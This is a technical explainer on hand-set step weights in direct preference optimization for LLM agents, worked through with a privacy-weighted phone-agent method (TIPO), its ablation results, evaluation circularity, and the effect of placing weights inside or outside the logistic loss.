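# Hand-Set Step Weights in Agent Preference Training: When They Preserve Preferences and When They Distort Them

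## Step weights in agent preference training

Preference training uses pairs of examples, with one in each pair marked as better, to shift an AI system towards behaving like the better one. In chatbot training, each example is a single answer. Developers also use the technique to train agents, which work through a task one action at a time, so a comparison may span dozens of actions, only a few of which explain why one example was preferred. Some training methods therefore give each action a step weight, a number that sets how much the action counts. Designers often fix these weights beforehand with a rule, such as giving more weight to privacy-related actions or to early ones. An agent trained under such a rule may learn the preference people had in mind or something that only resembles it, and telling the two apart requires some terminology and one formula.

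Most current agents are built around a large language model. *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these agents, which initiate actions, plan ahead and pick their own tools, from models that call a search engine or a calculator only when a prompt requires it. Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate recorded attempts at tasks, which come from human experts, stronger models or the agent's own exploration. Preference training then starts from the resulting model.

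### One task, done two ways

Suppose a phone agent has to open a YouTube link in the Edge browser. (*Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent trained with privacy-based weights, and its data include a task of this kind.) In one successful attempt, the agent opens Edge, taps the address bar, pastes the link, accepts tracking, and plays the video. In another, it opens Edge, switches to a private window, taps the address bar, pastes the link, refuses tracking, plays the video, and clears the browsing history.

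Each of these actions, together with the screen where the agent takes it, is a step. The full sequence of steps is a trajectory, which has five steps in the first attempt and seven in the second. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, given as probabilities. On the screen that asks about tracking, for example, a policy might give "accept" a probability of 0.8 and "refuse" 0.2. A reward is a number that grades a step or a finished attempt. Many agent tasks give only one reward, at the end, for success or failure, and the two attempts would receive the same one.

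A preference pair consists of the two trajectories and a label for which one is better, and the label breaks the tie. The seven-step trajectory is preferred for a user who cares about privacy, but the same two trajectories get the opposite label for a user who wants the video with the least fuss.

### The DPO loss

A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for single answers. Earlier methods first fitted a separate model of the reward and then trained the policy against it. DPO does the job with one loss, a number that training tries to make small. For one pair it is

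L = −log σ( β · log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β · log[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

Here x is the task with its context, y_w is the preferred item ("w" for win), and y_l is the rejected one ("l" for lose). The policy being trained is π, and the reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy from before preference training. Each logarithm is a log ratio, which is zero if training has left an item's probability unchanged, positive if training has raised it, and negative if training has lowered it. A larger value of the constant β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The expression inside the outer brackets is the margin, which σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns into a number between 0 and 1. Training averages L over all pairs.

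Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula by assuming the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one item to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. They then take the policy that maximises reward minus a penalty for diverging from the reference. For that policy, an item's reward equals β times its log ratio plus a term that depends only on x. Subtracting one item's reward from the other's cancels this term and leaves the margin.

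Suppose the reference policy produces the preferred trajectory with probability 0.02 and the rejected one with probability 0.10 (real trajectories have far smaller probabilities, but only ratios matter). Before training, both log ratios are zero, so the margin is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. After some training, the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.05. The log ratios are now log 2 = 0.693 and log ½ = −0.693, and with β = 0.5 the margin is 0.5 × (0.693 + 0.693) = 0.693. That gives σ = 0.667 and a loss of 0.405. The loss has fallen even though the agent still produces the rejected trajectory a little more often than the preferred one, because the loss measures how the probabilities have changed relative to the reference policy.

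The next update is also smaller, because DPO scales it by σ(−margin), which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.333. This factor is part of the loss and applies to the whole pair, whereas a step weight applies to individual steps within the pair.

### Whole trajectories and single steps

The probability of a trajectory is a product: the agent's probability for each action, times the environment's probability for each response. The environment's part is the same under π and π_ref and drops out of the ratio. What remains, after taking logarithms, is a sum over steps:

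log ratio of a trajectory = Σ_t log[ π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) ]

where s_t is the situation at step t and a_t the action. A step weight multiplies one term of this sum. Ordinary DPO on trajectories has every weight equal to 1.

The summed log ratio does not show which steps changed. A value of 0.693 could mean that "refuse tracking" has become twice as likely and nothing else has changed, or that each of fourteen steps, most of them taps no user cares about, has become about 5 percent more likely. The loss is the same in both cases. According to *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), comparing whole trajectories gives a stable signal tied to the final result but makes it harder to tell which part of a long interaction produced it.

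The alternative is to compare single steps. In the version Gao and colleagues describe, the reference model proposes its own action at some step of an expert trajectory and carries the task to the end, and the loss compares its continuation with the expert's. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, compare only the actions themselves. At each expert step they sample four candidate actions from the agent in training, discard any equivalent to the expert's action, and use the most likely remaining one as the rejected action. Both actions in the pair then belong to the same situation, and there is no need to run the rest of the task. A weight in this kind of loss multiplies the margin of one such comparison.

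The choice matters because agent tasks can be long. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment (working out which actions caused a result), puts typical agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns. If a single wrong tool call at turn 3 makes such an attempt fail, whole-trajectory training penalises the dozens of correct actions after it just as much. Trajectories are also getting longer. One system covered in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) trained on trajectories of more than a hundred steps across phones, desktops and the web.

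Judging each step separately does not remove the problem. One can replay the task several times from a given step and average the results, but each replay takes time, and the average of a handful is noisy. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result also depends on later actions, the environment's responses and the length of the trajectory. In an example from Zhang that no amount of logged data would resolve, an agent's action always matches a hidden coin toss and the reward is always 1. These logs are equally consistent with the action raising or lowering the reward on average. Without rerunning the task from the same hidden state, even the sign of the action's credit is unknown.

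### Where step weights come from

The simplest source is position in the sequence. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, noticed that the extra term in the DPO derivation depends on the current situation, and so no longer cancels once situations change from step to step. Their repair penalises the agent for visiting different situation–action pairs than the reference does, instead of penalising its action choices alone, and it also normalises for length. The loss that comes out gives the step at position t (counting from zero) in a trajectory of T steps the weight

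φ(t, T) = γ^t · (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Early steps weigh more partly because the chance of reaching any later situation depends on every action before it, so an early step's log ratio enters the sum again at each later position. In the seven-step trajectory above, with γ = 0.9, opening Edge has a weight of 1, switching to the private window 0.81, refusing tracking 0.34 and clearing the history 0.10.

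*LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) uses the same weights for agents that work at a command line. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) applies a similar decay to tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and sets γ below 1 on empirical grounds. *SDPO* (2025) rejects such discounts, arguing that every situation–action pair should count equally in the sum, regardless of position. Position weights therefore involve a designer's choice even where a derivation supplies the formula.

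A second source of step weights is the category of action. Lin and colleagues score privacy-related actions from a list and weight steps by the difference in score. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which concerns agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives more weight to the tokens that name an action and its place on the screen than to the reasoning before them. If the agent picks the right type of action with the wrong details, *MAGA* (2026) multiplies the weight of the whole action by a fixed factor. If the type is wrong, it puts the extra weight on the type and gives the details zero weight.

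Changing how often a category of steps appears in the data can have much the same effect as setting step weights. *AndroidControl-Curated* (2025) fixed a target mix of taps, typing, scrolling and swipes and drew every training batch to match. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) raised the share of rare actions from 19.9 percent to about 40 percent, which multiplies the weight of a rare action relative to a common one by roughly 2.7.

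Other weights come from outcomes. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, go back to failed attempts, swap in a different action at a suspect step and let the agent continue. They train on the step only if the attempt then succeeds, which amounts to weighting such steps 1 and the rest 0. Other weights come from models trained on the data. In *TIS-DPO* (2024), a token's weight depends on how far two models disagree about it, one biased towards high-reward text and the other towards low-reward text. In *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026), the weights come from the imitation-trained model's confidence at each turn.

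Position and category weights are hand-set because a designer's rule or formula fixes them. Weights from outcomes or from trained models are not. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since Li and colleagues choose numerical thresholds for what counts as suspect, and the *MAGA* rule considers whether the agent's action was correct. The source of the number decides whether a weight is hand-set. The *MAGA* weights are hand-set because a designer chose the numbers, while those of Li and colleagues are not, because a rerun of the task can change a 1 to a 0.

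### Three questions about a weighted objective

Step weights have to be judged against a standard outside the weights themselves. That standard is the intended preference, meaning the ranking of whole trajectories that the user or designer would give on reflection. The ranking covers whole trajectories because the value of a step depends on its context. For example, refusing camera access protects privacy in a shopping app but ruins a video call. Reflection is needed because labels contain mistakes and a rule written in advance can omit cases that its writer would recognise at once.

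People conflate three questions about step weights that can have different answers: whether the weights preserve the ranking of trajectories, whether they preserve the best policy, and whether the trained model behaves well in new situations. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to a reward preserve which of its consequences, and its results separate the first two questions.

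If weighting changes the scores of three trajectories from 10, 6 and 5 to 10, 5 and 6, the ranking changes, but an agent that can choose any of the three still picks the same one. When outcomes are random, the best policy can change even if the ranking stays the same. For example, scores of 0, 1 and 10 rank three outcomes in the same order as scores of 0, 9 and 10. If the agent must choose between the middle outcome for certain and a coin toss between the worst and the best, the toss is worth 5 on average, so the best policy takes the toss under the first scoring and the middle outcome under the second. This is why Skalse and colleagues conclude that rankings alone are not enough to find the best policy in environments with random outcomes.

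In new situations, a model can also go wrong even when the objective is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave a language model ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had two unknowns, and in each dialogue the computer asked for their values before answering. When the researchers then asked the model to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was. The examples were all correct, but they fitted "ask for what is missing" and "ask something before answering" equally well, and the model's behaviour matched the second.

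### The case for hand-set weights

The argument for setting weights by hand comes down to four premises.

1. Few steps carry the preference. Lin and colleagues describe privacy-relevant actions as sparse but critical. Their 302 trajectories hold about 8,200 steps, some 27 each, and they required each pair to contain at least one action that told the two kinds of user apart. Li and colleagues needed supervision at only 16 percent of steps. The rare actions in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, such as asking the user a question or pressing and holding, are a fifth of all steps and often the only way to reach a particular state of an app.

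2. Equal weighting drowns those steps. If every step counts the same, neutral taps supply most of the training signal. The argument in *AndroidControl-Curated* is that taps so dominate phone data that a model concentrates on them and neglects rarer skills that it also needs. Before the Qwen designers changed the mix, their agent scored 71.5 percent on rare actions against 88.3 percent on common ones, a gap they put down to thin coverage in the data.

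3. The designer can name them in advance. Someone who knows that a user cares about privacy can write down "refuse the permission", "disable tracking" and "log out" without having seen a single training pair. Lin and colleagues did roughly this. Their annotation rules list categories of action with a score for each, and a language model helps only to recognise the same action under different wordings.

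4. Weighting them up teaches the preference itself. On this premise the agent does not merely refuse more permissions; it comes to favour trajectories that expose less of the user's information, including in apps that the designer never considered. Lin and colleagues credit their weights with directing the model to the decisions that truly reflect the difference between users. For the Qwen agent, the score on rare actions rose to 77.9 percent after training on the new mix, and its designers take this as evidence that training can selectively strengthen decisions that are infrequent but have large effects.

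## A case in detail: privacy weights for a phone agent

All four premises apply to the phone agent of Lin and colleagues. Their training method, Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization (TIPO, April 2026), modifies DPO by adding the step weights based on privacy scores and switching off some positions that exist only to make the trajectories equally long.

### The training data

The agent learns to serve two types of user. A privacy-first user wants to disclose little and leave few traces, while a utility-first user accepts default settings and takes the direct route. Annotators carried out 151 tasks on a phone, in areas such as shopping, payments, food delivery and backups, doing each task once in each role. The agent's input includes the user type, which also determines which of the two trajectories counts as better.

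Eight annotators spent about 40 hours each on this work. They followed written rules for each role, and a second annotator checked every trajectory against the rules. The rules and checks make the labels consistent, but the labels record which role an annotator was playing, and no phone owner said which trajectory they would have preferred.

After the usual imitation stage, Lin and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on the preference pairs with TIPO or a rival method. The model is a planner that writes each step as a short description, such as tapping the search bar, and leaves the exact tap to another component. Both the training and the results concern these written plans.

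### From action scores to step weights

The two trajectories for a task usually differ in length, so they have to be lined up first. A language model helps find where they diverge, a person checks the result, and the shorter trajectory gets a placeholder called "no_action" wherever the other has an extra step. In the YouTube example, the five-step trajectory gets placeholders opposite "switch to a private window" and "clear the history".

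Each aligned position t then has its own margin:

z_t = β · ( log[ π(a_t⁺ | x_t) / π_ref(a_t⁺ | x_t) ] − log[ π(a_t⁻ | x_t) / π_ref(a_t⁻ | x_t) ] )

Here a_t⁺ is the action in the preferred trajectory, a_t⁻ the action in the rejected one, and x_t the task with the situation and history at that point. The step weight comes from the list of scores:

Δs_t = Score(a_t⁺) − Score(a_t⁻)

α_t = clip(Δs_t / Δmax, 0, 1)^γ

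Δmax is the largest score difference, and "clip" replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The exponent γ has nothing to do with the discount factor of the same name. It controls how steeply weights rise with the score difference: with γ = 2, half the maximum difference earns a quarter of the maximum weight. Last comes the gate m_t, which is 0 if the preferred action is a placeholder and 1 otherwise. The loss at a position is

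L_t = −log σ( m_t · α_t · z_t )

The main text of the paper leaves the scores to an appendix, so the ones used here are invented. For a privacy-first user, let switching to a private window and refusing tracking score 2 each, clearing the history 1, accepting tracking −2, and everything else 0, placeholders included. For a utility-first user, reverse the signs. (The scores have to depend on the user in some such way. If refusing tracking scored 2 for everyone, the decisive steps in every utility-first pair would have negative differences and weigh nothing.) With Δmax = 4 and γ = 1, the pair looks like this:

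| Position | Seven-step trajectory | Five-step trajectory | Weight × gate, privacy-first user | Weight × gate, utility-first user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open Edge | open Edge | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | switch to private window | no_action | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| 3 | tap address bar | tap address bar | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | paste link | paste link | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | refuse tracking | accept tracking | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | play video | play video | 0 | 0 |
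| 7 | clear history | no_action | 0.25 | 0.25 × 0 = 0 |

Suppose that at position 5, for the privacy-first user, the reference policy refuses tracking with probability 0.2 and accepts it with probability 0.8, and training has brought both to 0.5. The log ratios are log 2.5 = 0.916 and log 0.625 = −0.470, so with β = 0.5 the margin is 0.693. The weight is 1, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.405. At position 7, weighting would shrink the same margin to 0.173, for a loss of 0.610. Because the weight sits inside σ, its effect on learning also depends on how far training has progressed. Wherever the weight or the gate is zero, the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693 regardless of the policy, so that position has no effect on training.

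### What drops out of the loss

Positions 1, 3, 4 and 6 have zero weight because both trajectories contain the same action there. Setting these weights to zero has no effect, because if a_t⁺ and a_t⁻ are the same action in the same context, their log ratios are equal and the margin is zero under any weight. The weights can matter only at positions where the actions differ. This is a problem for the second premise, that neutral taps supply most of the training signal when every step counts equally, because once the trajectories are aligned, the taps they share supply none.

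Some of those positions also get zero weight. In a photo-sharing task, for example, the privacy-first annotator might remove the location from the file before sharing it, by choosing a different option in the sharing menu from the utility-first annotator. If the list has no entry for this, both actions score 0 and the agent learns nothing from the choice in the preference stage, even if it was the main reason to prefer the trajectory. With unweighted training, the agent would have learned from it. The agent still learns something about it in the imitation stage, which copies every step, listed or not.

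More seriously, clipping the weight at zero means that, for a given type of user, this stage of training can only push towards the action with the higher score. Suppose a food delivery app needs to know where the user is. One trajectory shares the phone's location once, and the other types the home address into a profile that the app keeps. A privacy-first user might well prefer the first. But if granting a permission scores −2 and typing an address scores 0, then Δs is −2 and the weight is 0, so a label in favour of the first trajectory adds nothing to the loss. Labels affect only which comparisons count, so users can't correct a mistaken score, however many of them object.

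Such conflicts are probably rare in this dataset, since the annotators followed rules and their colleagues checked that they had. They would be more common with labels from ordinary users. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked about 200 people which data an AI assistant might share on their behalf. For entertainment and smart-home tasks, around 85 percent either allowed everything or refused everything, which a simple rule could capture. For shopping, finance and travel, only 32 to 44 percent did. The ten participants whose choices varied most within a domain all rated privacy as very important, and in finance they often refused to share bank account numbers while allowing their tax filing status or savings goals. A single score for "refuse the permission" would misrepresent about half of what these people care about.

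The gate mostly affects utility-first users, whose trajectories tend to be shorter. These users want, in part, an agent that doesn't bother with private windows or clearing the history. Those steps are at positions 2 and 7, and the gate removes both, so only one of the seven positions is left to reflect the preference. The gate is there because without it the agent would learn to write "no_action", which accomplishes nothing on a phone. But the placeholder has displaced a real alternative. With Edge open, the privacy-first annotator switches to a private window and the utility-first annotator taps the address bar. Comparing those two actions would teach the agent to skip the private window, but the alignment moves the tap down one position, where it is paired with an identical tap and the two cancel.

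The gate stays open when the placeholder is on the rejected side, as it is for the privacy-first user. The margin at position 7 can then grow because the agent becomes more likely to clear the history, which helps the user, or because it becomes less likely to write "no_action", which does not.

### Results and ablation

Lin and colleagues count two kinds of action in each plan and compare the counts with those in the annotator's trajectory. Protective actions limit exposure, and risky actions are convenient but may increase it. A privacy-first user should get many protective and few risky actions, and a utility-first user the reverse. Compliance is the average of the protective-action rate for privacy-first users and the risky-action rate for utility-first users. "Persona distinction" is the share of tasks on which the agent's plans for the two users differ clearly enough in the right direction.

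To see what each part of TIPO contributes, Lin and colleagues also trained with the weights alone and with the gate alone. In the table, arrows show which direction is better and dashes mark unreported figures.

| Method | Step success (%) | Protective, privacy-first ↑ | Risky, privacy-first ↓ | Protective, utility-first ↓ | Risky, utility-first ↑ | Compliance ↑ | Persona distinction (%) ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
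| No training | 39.29 | 16.13 | 88.89 | 78.57 | 65.31 | 40.72 | 48.15 |
| Imitation only | 65.17 | 35.60 | 37.04 | 32.38 | 38.12 | 36.86 | 59.26 |
| DPO | 65.34 | 28.20 | 14.81 | 46.67 | 35.67 | 31.94 | 59.26 |
| Gate alone | 65.26 | 29.84 | – | – | 41.20 | 35.52 | 59.26 |
| Weights alone | 65.59 | 40.54 | – | – | 37.32 | 38.93 | 62.96 |
| TIPO | 65.60 | 42.85 | 29.63 | 15.71 | 49.59 | 46.22 | 66.67 |

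The weights do seem to do something. Every trained method used the same model, the same data and the same split, with both trajectories for a task always on the same side of it, so the agent could not profit from having seen the other user's version of a test task. Under those conditions, weights alone raised compliance from 31.94 to 38.93, and adding the gate brought it to 46.22. Step success hardly moved. (It measures how well the agent's steps match the annotator's, so 65.60 does not mean that the agent completed two thirds of the tasks.)

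The weights and the gate also affect different users, much as the formulas would suggest. Weights alone raised the protective rate for privacy-first users by 12 points but the risky rate for utility-first users by less than 2. Adding the gate raised the utility-first rate by another 12 points. Without the gate, a placeholder compared with a protective action in a utility-first pair would get a positive weight, so training would reinforce an output that is useless on a phone.

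Using DPO as the baseline makes the gains look somewhat larger, because DPO starts from the imitation-trained model, whose compliance was 36.86, and lowers it. Compared with the imitation-trained model, weights alone gained about 2 points and the full method about 9. Compliance is also an odd measure by itself. The untrained model scores 40.72, higher than every method except TIPO, because it takes risky actions for all users, including at a rate of 88.89 for privacy-first users. Lin and colleagues therefore also average the two rates that should be low. TIPO has the lowest average of all the methods, at 22.67, compared with 30.74 for DPO and 34.71 for imitation.

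The averages don't show a trade-off for privacy-first users. TIPO took more protective actions than DPO (42.85 against 28.20), but it also took twice as many risky ones (29.63 against 14.81). Someone who minds an accepted tracker more than they value a refused permission could reasonably choose the DPO agent. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* that an agent which fails early looks "artificially clean" because it never reaches the risky screens. That doesn't obviously explain DPO's lower rate of risky actions, because its step success for privacy-first users was slightly higher than TIPO's (70.31 against 69.08 percent). It is also unclear whether the weights or the gate raised TIPO's rate above DPO's, because the ablation doesn't report it. Compared with the imitation-trained model, TIPO took more protective actions and fewer risky ones.

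The best evidence for the method is the rate of 15.71 in the utility-first column, about half the imitation-trained model's 32.38 and a third of DPO's 46.67. If the agent had simply learned to favour whatever the designers scored as protective, it would have done so for every user, and this rate would have risen. So the agent does adjust its behaviour to the user it is told about. It is less clear why the rate fell so far, since the gate removes any direct signal against unnecessary protective steps. The agent may have generalised from the remaining comparisons, such as accepting tracking over refusing it.

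Persona distinction gives weaker support because the test set appears to have only 27 tasks. Lin and colleagues do not state its size in the main text, but every overall score is a multiple of 1/27 (13/27 for the untrained model, 16/27 for DPO and 18/27 for TIPO). TIPO's scores on the three groups of tasks fit 4 of 6, 4 of 5 and 10 of 16, which add up to 18 of 27. Weighting the three groups' protective rates by 6, 5 and 16 also gives the overall 42.85 to within rounding, although the same weighting gives 67.0 for step success instead of 65.60. If so, TIPO succeeded on 18 tasks and the two best rival methods on 17 each. One task is 3.7 percentage points, while the standard error of such a score is about 9. Lin and colleagues report no repeated runs that might show whether the lead is real.

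TIPO's protective rate for privacy-first users was 96.89 on account and file tasks, 49.84 on browsing, and 23.33 on transactions such as shopping and booking. Lin and colleagues explain that account tasks offer explicit choices, such as whether to save a file locally or upload it, whereas privacy in a purchase involves softer trade-offs within a shared sequence of steps. If so, the third premise, that a designer can name the important steps in advance, fits some tasks much better than others. But the 96.89 comes from just five tasks, if the inferred counts are right. There are also no DPO figures by task group, so transactions may just be harder for any method.

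### What a score built from rules can measure

Lin and colleagues base the persona scores on predefined rules about behaviour, and an automated judge decides when two differently worded steps mean the same thing. They used the same prompts for every method and inspected a sample by hand, so the comparison between methods is fair. But the annotators' instructions, the step weights and the test scores all rest on designers' rules about the same kinds of action. The test can therefore show that an agent has learned to follow such rules, but not whether the rules are right.

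In the delivery example, suppose the designers' rules count refusing the location permission as protective, and the annotator playing the privacy-first user refused it too. An agent that always refuses, and types the home address into a permanent profile, gets a better protective score even though the app now stores the user's address. The error in the rule raises the score at every stage, and nothing in the evaluation would reveal it. The evaluation lacks construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure.

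The two user types are inspired by the work of the privacy researcher Alan Westin, whose index sorted people into fundamentalists, pragmatists and the unconcerned. Woodruff, Pihur and colleagues (2014) note in *Would a Privacy Fundamentalist Sell Their DNA for $1000* that earlier research had found no robust correlation between these categories and what people do or intend to do. An agent could therefore play a privacy fundamentalist perfectly and still be a poor match for most people who would describe themselves that way.

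Having a language model stand in for the user would not help much. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) gave nine models information about 1,000 real people and had them predict those people's answers about sharing data. The best model got 40.4 percent right when told about a person's privacy attitudes and experience with AI, and 36.3 percent without that information. Attitudes alone were often a worse guide than experience alone, because people who say they worry about privacy do not always act on it. Flemings and Annavaram conclude that evaluations of privacy decisions should rest on data from real users.

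Other researchers have guarded against this kind of circularity. *MedAD-R1* (2026), on a model that interprets medical images, calls it "circular evaluation" when the judge that supplied the training reward also scores the result. It instead uses a panel of three unrelated models that took no part in training. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) also hid the training rubric from its two outside judges, who rated answers for overall quality, and the gains remained. For TIPO, the equivalent would be to show phone owners pairs of plans, without saying which method produced each, and ask which they would want.

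An easier check would be to test the agent against somebody else's rules. Tang and colleagues built ten mock apps that record everything an agent types into a form, even if it never submits the form. Their most persistent finding, across five leading models, was that agents fill in optional personal details that the task does not need. A list of actions like "refuse" and "log out" could easily miss this, because whether typing a date of birth is harmless depends on whether the field is required. Tang and colleagues also rely on rules, and they say theirs is not the only correct privacy policy, but an agent trained on different rules could not have learned to satisfy these in particular. They also count how often an agent both finishes the task and respects privacy, so an agent gets no credit for protecting privacy by failing early. Claude Opus 4.6 finished 82.8 percent of tasks, but only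 47.2 percent with acceptable privacy.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer still to the intended preference by fixing what one particular user wants in each task. It uses an invented phone owner with 3,051 past activities and 130 requests that leave details out. The best agent carried out 91.6 percent of the required operations but got everything right for the user in only 47.7 percent of tasks. In 11 tasks the request contradicts the user's habits, so an agent that follows those habits fails. Ning and colleagues caution that a correct outcome does not prove that the user is satisfied, since the agent may have pestered the user with questions or made a lucky guess.

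Any of these tests on TIPO requires the trained model, or the data and scores to retrain it. Lin and colleagues have promised to release their code and dataset. On 23 June 2026, the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, still listed the release as forthcoming and linked to no model or dataset. Tang and colleagues have published their code, apps and agent trajectories.

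## What a weight does to the loss on a single step

Lin and colleagues multiply the margin by the step weight before computing the loss. They could instead have computed the loss first and multiplied it by the weight. The two methods have identical effects at the very start of training, but after long training they can give the larger margin to different steps.

### Outside or inside the logistic loss

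For one comparison between two actions with margin z, the unweighted loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), which is −log σ(z) written out. A weight α can go in either of two places:

outside: L = α · log(1 + e^(−z))

inside: L = log(1 + e^(−αz))

The gradient with respect to z measures how hard training pushes on the margin:

outside: dL/dz = −α · σ(−z)

inside: dL/dz = −α · σ(−αz)

Both gradients are negative, so training raises the margin. With an outside weight, the gradient shrinks toward zero as z grows, just as it does for an unweighted step. With an inside weight, it shrinks with αz instead, so a step with a small α still has a noticeable gradient at margins where an unweighted step has almost none.

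In the YouTube example, refusing tracking had a weight of 1 and clearing the history a weight of 0.25. The sizes of the gradients are:

| Weight | At z = 0 | At z = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| 0.25, outside | 0.125 | 0.0045 |
| 0.25, inside | 0.125 | 0.067 |

DPO starts every pair at z = 0. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021) point out in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* that the two placements give the same gradient there, so the first column doesn't distinguish them. At z = 4, the inside weight gives the "unimportant" step almost four times the gradient of the important one.

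### Where the margin settles

Labels on the same comparison don't always agree. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, a method for training on unreliable labels, distinguish plain mistakes, which flip a label with a fixed probability, from close calls, where a flip is more likely the nearer the two options are in quality. Either way, suppose a share p of the labels favours action A over action B and the rest favour B. A label for B reverses the sign of the margin, so the average loss with an outside weight is

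α · [ p · log(1 + e^(−z)) + (1 − p) · log(1 + e^z) ]

When the weight α multiplies the loss, the derivative with respect to the margin z is α · (σ(z) − p). This is zero when σ(z) = p, so the best margin is logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which does not depend on α. When the weight is inside the sigmoid, the derivative is α · (σ(αz) − p), and the best margin is logit(p)/α.

If 80 percent of labels favour the protective action at each step, the best margin is 1.39 for refusing tracking, which has a weight of 1, and 5.55 for clearing the history, which has an inside weight of 0.25. The margin is β times the change in the log odds of A over B, so with β = 0.5 the odds rise by a factor of 16 for refusing tracking and 65,536 for clearing the history. Although the designer gave clearing the history a quarter of the weight, training strengthens the agent's preference for it far more than its preference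 for refusing tracking.

An inside weight gives each step its own β, because αz contains the product αβ. Lowering a step's weight therefore lets the policy move further from the reference at that step.

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) found in *GAW-PO* that standard DPO got sharply worse as they reduced β. Methods that vary β have had mixed results. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adjusts β separately for each pair, according to how the model's preference responds to a small change in β, and reports better scores than earlier methods on chatbot benchmarks. But Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, had worse results when they reran *β-DPO* (2024), which adjusts β during training, on a model with 8 billion parameters. Its answers beat those of ordinary DPO on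 fewer than 9 percent of prompts and were more than twice as long. They had not fully retuned its settings, so the method may do better.

Khorasani and colleagues also interpret an inside weight statistically. They model the chance that someone prefers A as σ(reward difference / noise scale), so an inside weight corresponds to one over the noise scale. Setting the weight to 0.25 therefore assumes that the labels on this step are four times as noisy. If 80 percent of such noisy labels still agree, the underlying preference must be very strong, which is why the margin is large. That inference makes sense if the labels are noisy, but a designer who gives a step a low weight usually means that the step hardly matters.

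The agent does learn the important step first. In a simple model where each margin moves at a speed equal to its gradient, the step with weight 1 reaches a margin of 1 after about 6.6 units of training time, and the step with an inside weight of 0.25 reaches it after about 15. At around 21 units, the second step overtakes the first, which has almost stopped, and continues towards a margin of 5.55. A designer checking the agent could therefore see the intended order of importance early in training and the reverse later.

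### How an outside weight can still matter

An outside weight leaves the best margin unchanged only if each comparison has its own margin and the weight is the same whichever action wins. In a neural network, however, comparisons share parameters. Suppose an agent can't tell apart two screens that request the user's location. In a shopping app, 80 percent of labels favour refusing, and in a map app, 30 percent do. Both screens get the same margin z, and training moves σ(z) towards the weighted average of the two shares. With equal weights, that average is 0.55, which gives a margin of 0.20. If the shopping screen has four times the weight, the average is 0.70 and the margin is 0.85. Once the agent learns to tell the screens apart, the best margins are 1.39 for the shopping app and −0.85 for the map app, whatever the outside weights.

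The weight also matters when training includes regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme solutions. Lowering an outside weight shrinks the preference loss but not the penalty, so the best margin moves closer to zero. With a penalty of 0.05z² on each margin z and 80 percent agreement, the best margin is 0.90 for a weight of 1 and 0.46 for an outside weight of 0.25.

Limited data is another reason to weight. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) notes that equal weights are preferable with unlimited data, because the best model then matches the true distribution, but that unequal weights can help with real, finite datasets. It assigns weights to the word fragments that actually occurred, and such weights can shift the optimum even with unlimited data. A step weight that depends on which action won can do the same. If labels for refusing count fully and labels against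 it count a quarter, the best margin in the 80 percent case rises from 1.39 to 2.77, because the weighted labels now favor refusing 16 to 1.

### Labels that never disagree

If every label favours the same action, p is 1 and logit(p) is infinite. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so there is no finite best margin under either placement, and the outcome depends on when training stops. In the same simple model, the margins are:

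| Training time | Weight 1 | 0.25, outside | 0.25, inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 16.3 |

The gap between the first two columns approaches log 4, or 1.39. For a large margin, the loss is close to α · e^(−z), and multiplying an exponential by a constant only shifts it sideways. This shift stays constant as the margins grow, so its relative effect shrinks. An inside weight scales the margin, and the ratio of the third column to the first slowly approaches 4.

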